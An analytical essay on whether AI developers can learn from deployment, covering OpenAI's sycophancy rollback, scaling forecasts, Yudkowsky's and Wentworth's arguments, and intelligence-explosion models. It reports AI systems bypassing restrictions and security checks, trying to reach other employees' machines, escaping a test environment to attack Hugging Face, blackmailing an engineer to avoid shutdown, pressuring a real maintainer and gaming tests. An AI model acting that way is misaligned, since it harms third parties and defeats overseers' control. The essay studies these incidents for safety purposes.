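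OpenAI could move this quickly because it did not need to understand the fault before switching everyone back to an older version that worked better. Its explanation of the cause was still tentative on 2 May. The rollback by itself only returned ChatGPT to its earlier state, so any benefit to later models had to come from changes in how OpenAI reviewed them. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the measurements looked good, and invite volunteers to try some models early.

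The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If the update led one in a million of them to make a harmful decision, that would be 500 people.

### OpenAI's long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's July 2026 report describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI limited access to internal use and monitored what the model did. It found that when the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

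In one incident, the model had instructions to share its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public posting. It followed the benchmark's rules, bypassing a restriction on outside access to post the results. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' privately submitted solutions and worked around a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

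OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. A test designed for short tasks gives a persistent model little time to find a weakness. Many safety controls also examine actions one at a time, and each of the model's steps could look acceptable even if the whole sequence led to a result its users would not have approved.

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, as its 2025 argument requires. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. A new monitor reviewed each session as a whole and could pause it and alert the user, who could let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

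OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. It also acknowledged that the model might not repeat its earlier actions, because its behaviour is partly random and the situations were imperfectly reconstructed.

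The "low-severity" label may understate the danger of some missed cases. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. The harm was small partly because these attempts failed. Developers who want to learn from near misses should also rate them by what would have happened if the attempts had succeeded.

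OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The same day, according to Kahn, it discovered that its agents were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Thousands of agents had escaped from a test environment, and hundreds had joined the attack. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

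The attack weakens the July report as evidence for iterative deployment, because OpenAI had improved its safeguards for one internal deployment while agents elsewhere in the company could still escape. But OpenAI did apply the lesson about persistence, which it considered when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months later.

### Failures that people could notice and reverse

Both models failed in ways that would have been hard to predict by examining the parts separately. Each change to GPT-4o looked beneficial on its own, and so did many of the long-running model's steps. Such failures are the best argument for learning from use, because people had to see the parts working together before they knew what to test for.

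People could also notice both failures. Sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversations, and many users complained about it. The long-running model left a record of its actions, and in its comments and written reasoning it openly said that it was trying to get around the security check. OpenAI would have had much more trouble detecting a model that behaved well while monitored and concealed what it intended to do later. Its logs would have looked like those of a safe model, and staff might have widened access because of this.

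OpenAI could also reverse both failures, at least in the sense that it could stop the model and restore an earlier state. However, it could not fully undo the long-running model's public posting. The company quickly closed the posting, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and a series of record-setting entries later used its method. The method was a harmless way to train a small language model faster. If the model had published instructions for making a weapon, closing the posting would have come too late.

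## How fast can capabilities grow before correction falls behind?

A developer can learn from one system's failures only if the next system is similar enough for the lessons to apply. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explicitly assumes this and calls it approximate continuity. DeepMind expects general AI capabilities to rise fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and research effort increase, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can rise in calendar time.

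If the assumption holds, DeepMind's safeguards need to cover only the capabilities that the company can foresee over the next several increases in scale, not arbitrarily powerful systems. DeepMind can also build safeguards in advance, for example by improving its detection of misuse before models become good at hacking. Extending current trends provides enough foresight for this. The company must also know what its current models can do, and it values iterative deployment partly because users find abilities that its own staff have missed.

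DeepMind can tolerate a sudden gain that is not too large, too frequent or too general. A gain is too large if it takes a model in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Gains are too frequent if the company can't treat each one as an emergency. A gain is too general if it covers many abilities at once. A model that suddenly became excellent at writing malicious code, but no better at planning, would probably still fail at a complicated attack. DeepMind puts no figures on these limits, so people could disagree about whether a given jump exceeds them.

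A sharp enough acceleration in capabilities also counts as a jump, but only if it is sharp relative to inputs. If AI systems took over AI research and capabilities rose sharply within weeks, DeepMind would count their work as extra research effort, and the assumption would still hold. This makes the assumption hard for outsiders to refute, since they can't measure how much research a company's AI systems are doing.

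### Jumps in the history of technology

To estimate how often technology jumps, DeepMind relies on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Researchers looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, chose measures for each and collected historical data on those measures. They expressed the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a 95-year jump.

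The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, though the data for many of them were too patchy to be sure. Ten events, including the invention of nuclear weapons, clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

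About a third of the trends had at least one of these large, clear jumps. The rate across technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big discontinuities in 12 and estimated that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

DeepMind concludes that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard. It argues that research in such fields splits into many smaller problems. If all of them need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they are alternatives, lucky breakthroughs on some tend to be offset by slow progress on others.

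Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found in the AI Impacts data that large jumps were more common than Grace had thought, though still not that common. The jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of growth, which changed sharply in 15 of the trends. In 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. If AI follows this pattern, nobody should expect progress to return to its earlier pace after a jump.

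Steady improvement can also produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't challenge ships' record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown made the flight in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. A forecaster could have predicted this jump by tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by tracking the crossing record alone.

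The study is also weak support for DeepMind's assumption because it measures progress over time, while the assumption is about progress relative to inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, so the leap in explosive power came partly from a leap in spending. The historical record is better evidence of how often progress was abrupt than of how often it was faster than the growth in resources behind it.

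### Predicting test scores

Experiments on AI models test the assumption more directly. Researchers measure small models and extend the trend to larger ones. This method predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, very well, but developers care more about abilities, which they measure with standard tests called benchmarks.

DeepMind's plan cites three studies from 2024. Owen predicted overall scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting. Ruan's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying factors explained most of their scores.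 The main factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computing power increased 100,000-fold.

Individual tasks vary much more than these averages suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks in Gadre's data individually and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the others, scores fell, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before improving suddenly. Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. Scores on one common-sense quiz were erratic in one study but improved predictably with scale in another.

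Both findings can be true because surprises on separate tasks largely cancel out in an average. This fits DeepMind's expectation that surprises will be narrow. But some narrow abilities are dangerous, and a smooth average gives little warning of them.

Predictions of AI capabilities are becoming more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. Because it relies on earlier scores, it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

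A forecast about real products was also fairly accurate. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried six methods on 38 existing models and then predicted that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, according to a comment under *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. That score came three months after the forecast date, so this is only a rough check.

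### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described tasks on which models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then improve sharply. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted just by extending the smaller models' results. In one test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 failed this test, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but used about eight times as much training computation, later did better than chance.

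Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, to the way tests are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in the BIG-Bench tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the rest, so the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, and steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. When the three researchers gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose smoothly instead.

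This accounts for many of the jumps, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because harm can be all-or-nothing too. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any of them fails. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks. At 95% per step it will complete 36%, and at 99% it will complete 82%. DeepMind concedes that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find a measure that shows smooth progress only after they have seen the jump. Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar complaint about smooth trends.

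Some jumps also remain under better scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, varying only the random choices made in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do longer sums than those in the training data and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A developer that trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. No one can afford to repeat a frontier training run hundreds of times, so it is hard to know how much luck matters for frontier models.

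*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that carefully chosen measures remove some of the irregularity but not all. The evidence for DeepMind's narrower claim is stronger. DeepMind searched the literature for jumps in performance from chance to above 90% and found only a few. It describes two, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models, and both came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power. Developers who increase scale in smaller steps have a better chance of seeing such a rise while it is under way.

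However, capabilities can also jump without scaling. DeepMind points out that someone outside the company could discover a better way to prompt or equip a model already on the market. Users would then suddenly have access to capabilities that had never gone through safety testing.

### The surprise of Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Companies using Mythos Preview also found many more weaknesses than before, but they were spending much more on the search, so that increase is weaker evidence of the model's ability.

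The gain went beyond hacking. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's results on the company's own version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Progress on that index was between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which model marks the start of the new trend.

This was a jump relative to calendar time, but it may not have been one relative to inputs. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi found it unsurprising because Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier models. Yet according to the LessWrong post, one outside guess at its training computation, about 10²⁷ operations, is close to the industry's long-term trend. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and has kept the details confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check DeepMind's assumption, because that would require plotting the model's capability against its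 inputs.

Mythos Preview seems to have been an isolated surprise. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, though it was also less capable. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, was on the expected trendline for automating AI research, and testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supported this. By DeepMind's standards, the surprise was moderate and infrequent, but fairly general.

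### Growth during one correction cycle

Even perfect continuity in inputs doesn't guarantee enough time to correct problems. *Continuity Assumptions*, another LessWrong post, argues that continuity helps because there will be intermediate systems, such as models that try to deceive people but are still bad at it. Developers can catch and learn from these models. One commenter imagines an AI that goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, passing through every stage. The post's author replies that a developer with good oversight could still stop the training in time. Another commenter doubts this, since a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving.

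If capability doubles every D months and a correction cycle, from noticing a failure to restoring access, takes L months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during the cycle. The table uses a three-month cycle. As an example of capability, it uses the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. It starts at 12 hours, about the figure the LessWrong post on Mythos gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

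| Doubling time (D) | Growth in one cycle | A 12-hour limit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.35 times | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 1.68 times | 20 hours |
| 0.4 months | 181 times | about 2,200 hours |

The longer doubling times are close to published estimates for this measure. The shortest is hypothetical and represents progress ten times as fast as a four-month doubling. At that speed, engineers start work on an AI that can handle a day or two of human work and finish with one that can handle more than a year of it.

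This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the doubling time and the cycle length stay constant. An AI that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and some fixes may work on systems far more capable than the one that failed. Developers can also run several cycles at once, or stop training until one is complete.

In the formula, capability growth during a cycle depends on the ratio of L to D. Capability less than doubles only if the cycle is shorter than the doubling time, so with a doubling time of 0.4 months, developers would have to complete a cycle in less than about 12 days. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within that time, but it took months to work out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

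### Can AI-assisted safety work keep pace?

DeepMind expects correction to speed up as well, because AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in safety (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). If AI speeds up capability growth and correction equally, L/D and the growth in each cycle stay the same. A leap in capabilities that looked sudden in calendar time would look more ordinary relative to the amount of thinking that had gone into preparing for it.

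The argument is sound only if AI speeds up almost the entire cycle. Suppose the doubling time falls from 4 months to 0.4, and AI makes part of the three-month cycle ten times faster but leaves the rest unchanged.

| Share of the cycle that AI speeds up | New cycle length | Growth in one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 months | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 0.44 months | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 0.84 months | 4.3 times |
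| 50% | 1.65 months | 17 times |

If the share is 80%, even infinitely fast AI would leave 0.6 months of other work, during which capability would grow 2.8-fold.

Capability research has slow steps too, which helps DeepMind's case. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in an informal poll that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company thought this gain less than doubled its overall rate of progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If such bottlenecks persist, doubling times may never get near 0.4 months. Safety work could then keep up more easily, as long as its own bottlenecks were no worse.

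Human judgement is likely to be one of the worst bottlenecks. Someone has to decide whether a fix is good enough and whether to restore access. AI can gather and summarise the evidence, but people won't read or deliberate ten times faster. A developer could hand the decision to an AI, but the developer would already have to trust that AI, and the correction cycle is supposed to establish whether such trust is justified. DeepMind acknowledges that people would have to make decisions in periods that are short by human standards, and it wants methods that let people check AI-produced safety research efficiently.

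AI can only partly speed up observation of the real world. It can run huge numbers of trial tasks in parallel, which would help developers find rare failures in situations they know how to simulate. But it can't make slow effects appear sooner. If relying on a chatbot harms people after six months, no one can observe the harm in two weeks. Public records also lag behind discoveries, so when Epoch AI counted the software vulnerabilities that companies had reported in April and May 2026, it expected the totals to keep rising.

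Legislation is slower still. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators have to negotiate and vote on it, and companies need time to comply. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about a thousandfold in those 40 months. Governments can move faster in an emergency, or they can pass a law in advance so that they only have to take a measurement and make a decision when the danger arrives. But legislators who pass a law in advance must describe the danger before anyone has seen it, so they give up much of what they might have learned from deployment.

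## Why might deployment fail to teach what matters, even if progress is gradual?

Learning from deployment could fail even if AI capabilities grew slowly enough for developers to complete every correction cycle before the next model was ready, because people learn only from failures they survive and notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known argument is about a failure that nobody survives, and another, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about failures that nobody notices.

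### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out his argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which MIRI also publishes on its website. In 2025 he and Nate Soares made the case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence, but *Book Review*, a LessWrong post that mostly agrees with the book, explains that the claim is limited to superintelligence built under roughly present conditions, with something close to current techniques.

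Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, and estimates that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also accept a powerful AGI that fell well short of perfection, as long as it did the job people needed and had less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion of them. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* also set a practical standard, defining alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe.

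The argument starts from the premise that at some level of capability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. People can recover from a failure and try again only if the AI is below that level.

Developers can't train a dangerous system by letting it fail. They normally run a model, score what it does and adjust it. If a bad enough output would kill the people doing the scoring, developers have to do this with systems too weak to be dangerous and hope that the results carry over to stronger ones.

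Yudkowsky's next premise is that results from weaker AIs may not carry over to stronger ones, because the conditions change. An AI first has a real opportunity to overthrow its operators when it can expect to win, and no weaker AI has been in that position. Developers could stage a toy version of the situation and train the bad behaviour away, but he expects such patches to break in a far more intelligent system. He also reasons that if deliberate deception of developers is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AI has begun to deceive people.

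He also thinks nobody can check a model's goals by watching its behavior, because an AI that shares its developers' goals and one that is pretending to can behave identically. Looking inside the model would help, but training it against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

The last premise is about competition. Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A careful company that keeps its own AI weak therefore only delays the dangerous attempt, unless progress in chips and software stops everywhere. This premise is about politics rather than engineering, and MIRI is trying to make it false by campaigning for an international halt.

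If all this is right, the first alignment method anyone uses on a dangerous system will have to work without a realistic test. The stakes would then be enormous, but to show that disaster is likely, Yudkowsky also has to show that current methods would probably produce misaligned AI.

### Amodei's criticism of first principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes that further step in his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He agrees that powerful AI could get out of control, but criticises people who predict disaster from first principles, saying they assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be messier than that, and that models seem to pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from.

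Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals an AI has makes no difference. He says theorists talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because such an AI is easier to reason about. One that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other such things would still have a use for the resources that people need to live. Other critics of the essay add that power is useful for almost any goal, and that humanlike muddle may disappear as models become more capable.

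This addresses the complaint about single goals, but Amodei's evidence also bears on which motives a model ends up with. If one of them is real concern for people, the outcome could be very different from a world of paperclips and staples. Yudkowsky's question about carrying over remains, because that concern might not survive a large increase in ability. Amodei's scepticism about predicting from first principles how training will generalise applies equally to predicting from them that good behaviour will last.

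### Would intermediate systems be similar enough?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks much of "AGI Ruin" depends on sudden progress. He counts discontinuity as a significant part of 13 of its points, including the one about having to get alignment right on the first critical try. If progress is continuous, no model would go from hopeless at deception to lethal in a single training step, so developers can learn from models that are still bad at deceiving people. Clumsy attempts would also persuade more people that the danger is real. But Kulveit says that even if developers aligned each system almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

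In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that earlier deployments often don't resemble later ones closely enough. His example is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked through a valve, built up over 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, an excellent grasp of the physics and test chambers on Earth, but no chamber could reproduce those 11 months. The probe's journey was continuous, but that didn't prevent the failure.

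His other space example is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio so they could fix problems after it reached Mars. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. An AI developer could similarly lose the ability to correct a model if the model can interfere with its monitoring or with the people who would switch it off.

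Smooth growth in inputs can also produce a different kind of system. *takes on takeoff*, a forum post about discontinuities, describes a hypothetical technique that fails in small models but starts to work once developers have enough computing power. Many groups would already have tried it, so the change wouldn't require a brilliant new idea, but the resulting models might reason differently and earlier alignment methods might stop working. Developers would struggle to predict which of many failed ideas was about to work.

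Commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued over whether his critics had misrepresented his argument. Paul Christiano had earlier complained that Yudkowsky often slides from "one critical try" to "nothing to learn beforehand". One commenter replied that the dispute is about whether people will learn *enough*, and another that this is a question of quantity which the historical examples can't settle. The second commenter seems right. The loss of a space probe is a good reason to worry that real conditions will differ from tests, but we can't infer from it how much they will differ for AI.

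In the same discussion, Sam Marks of Anthropic suggested instead that each level of capability carries some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker AIs can substantially lower that risk. Preparation includes studying these AIs' failures, getting them to do alignment research and strengthening society's defences. If the risks at successive levels are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

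Marks and Yudkowsky's disagreement can be illustrated with invented numbers. With ten levels and a 5% risk at each, the chance of getting through all of them is about 60%. If preparation halves every risk, the chance rises to 78%. But if preparation halves the risk at only the first nine levels and does little at the tenth, where AI could for the first time win a conflict with humanity and the risk is 50%, the chance is only 40%, even though preparation worked at every earlier level.

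### Failures that nobody notices

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if the ordinary method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it works for alignment. He therefore thinks researchers should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. Fast takeoff and deliberate deception are two such cases, but he is more interested in simpler ones that need neither.

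Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors and stop the software from reporting others. Customers are no better off, and the company can no longer see what to fix. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to earn higher ratings, has the same fault. The training rewards good answers, but also mistakes that raters fail to spot. The model doesn't have to be clever or intend anything for this to happen.

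OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a mild example, since users' approval helped cause the problem and also helped the model pass review. But users noticed the problem within days, which is some evidence that training on approval doesn't hide everything. How much it hides is an empirical question, and presumably depends on whether it is easier for a model to do a task well or to make bad work look good.

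Wentworth expects developers to notice some problems and train the AI until they can no longer see those problems. He answers the objection that companies hide problems all the time and humanity is still here by saying that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. It works perfectly, and the plans spread before anyone asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Historically, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the harm. Slower AI progress would give slow harms time to appear, but this would help only if someone was measuring them.

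### Using each model to align the next

The usual reply to both men is that developers won't have to do this work alone. They could align a model about as capable as themselves, have it help align a slightly better one, and repeat. Kulveit thinks continuity makes this possible in principle. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post sees most of the hope in this approach, and adds that it makes the single critical try harder to identify. The critical moment might be when developers hand the research over to AIs, when the AIs could first take over if they conspired, or when they eventually build a superintelligence.

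Wentworth objects that people may be unable to judge the help an AI gives them. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI warns that the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a strange ceremony to spy on the castle. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and letting the AIs debate may not help. He could make some of the powder to test it, but that would mean mixing explosives on the advice of an AI he doesn't trust.

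Developers are in some respects better placed than the lord, because they can give AIs research problems with known answers and look for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case, although two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the work. This is reassuring about current assistants, but less informative about a model that recognised the test or would sabotage only when it expected to succeed.

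### Does alignment training carry over?

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behavior out. It measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

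| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on advice conversations gave the most encouraging result. In those conversations, a person faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it, yet Claude then behaved better when it faced temptation itself and could act. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related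 test, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on close copies of the tests improved the scores without reducing misbehaviour on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Wentworth had predicted this kind of failure, in which developers remove the visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause and lose a way of detecting the problem. Anthropic noticed in this case because it had kept other tests separate from the training.

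Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed different specifications of how a model should behave, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. They found that the models could learn different values from the same examples, depending on the documents. This is a promising way for developers to steer generalisation, but it also means that good behaviour in the examples is, by itself, weak evidence of which values a model has learned.

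Kutasov and colleagues concluded that examples of good behaviour are often not enough, and that the best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions are better than others or described its character more fully. But they worked mostly with Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models and have no systematic evidence about how well the methods will work on more capable models. Their tests also covered a limited set of situations, so they can't rule out others in which Claude would act harmfully. Lessons can evidently carry over from one situation to another, but developers can't assume they will, even between situations that current models already face.

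### The UK institute's replays

A model may also behave well because it treats the situation as a test. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.2 identified almost all traditional tests as tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, encountered a more confusing version of this problem in July 2026.

AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, some agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. It had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. According to Cyber Daily, AISI also said it had not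 previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to trick people.

One natural explanation is that the model thought it was all a game, and its written reasoning gives this some support. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model judged that GitHub, the site that hosts the code, was "genuinely real", but apparently concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

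In October, AISI published results from replaying the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed that the target was real, since a test could easily include the same statement. But it could evidently recognize that an action was harmful and still take it. Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on all its production models since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably received some of that training.

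Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Either better values or a better ability to recognize tests could explain the drop in attacks. A developer that counted only attacks would record the drop as progress in both cases.

### What experiments can settle

Researchers can measure whether training a model on advice improves its actions, whether a fix survives further training, and whether a model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a likely test. The results bear directly on Wentworth's worries and on Amodei's claim that models acquire humanlike motives. They also show that work on weaker models teaches something about stronger ones, which Yudkowsky doesn't deny.

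No experiment can safely show what an AI would do if it really could take over, because any AI that is safe to test for this must lack the ability. A long record of good behaviour is evidence that the next, slightly stronger model will behave well too, but a model that was waiting for its chance would produce the same record. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned, which is consistent with his view that the problem remains unsolved.

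Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, could narrow the gap, because researchers who could read a model's motives directly would depend less on its behaviour. They would still have to show that their tools worked on a model with reasons to evade them. Yudkowsky also assumes that if a careful developer stops, someone else will build the dangerous system. Researchers cannot check this by testing a model, because it depends on what companies and governments do.

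## Could software research alone set off an intelligence explosion?

The shortest doubling time in the correction-cycle example, 0.4 months, was hypothetical. Progress could become that fast in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-run research accelerates on existing hardware.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because improvements may get harder to find or the research may have to wait for something AI can't speed up.

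Tom Davidson published one of the first formal models of takeoff in 2023. It included spending on chips, hardware research and software research, with AI gradually taking over the research, so takeoff in such a model can be fast for several reasons at once. Davidson's later work isolates software by holding computing power fixed and starting on the day AI can do all the research. Companies would presumably keep buying chips, but holding computing power fixed makes it possible to see whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI software could run without more of them.

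### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers' worth of ideas to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Progress can slow even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months.

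If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a factor of exactly two, because the workforce also doubles each time.

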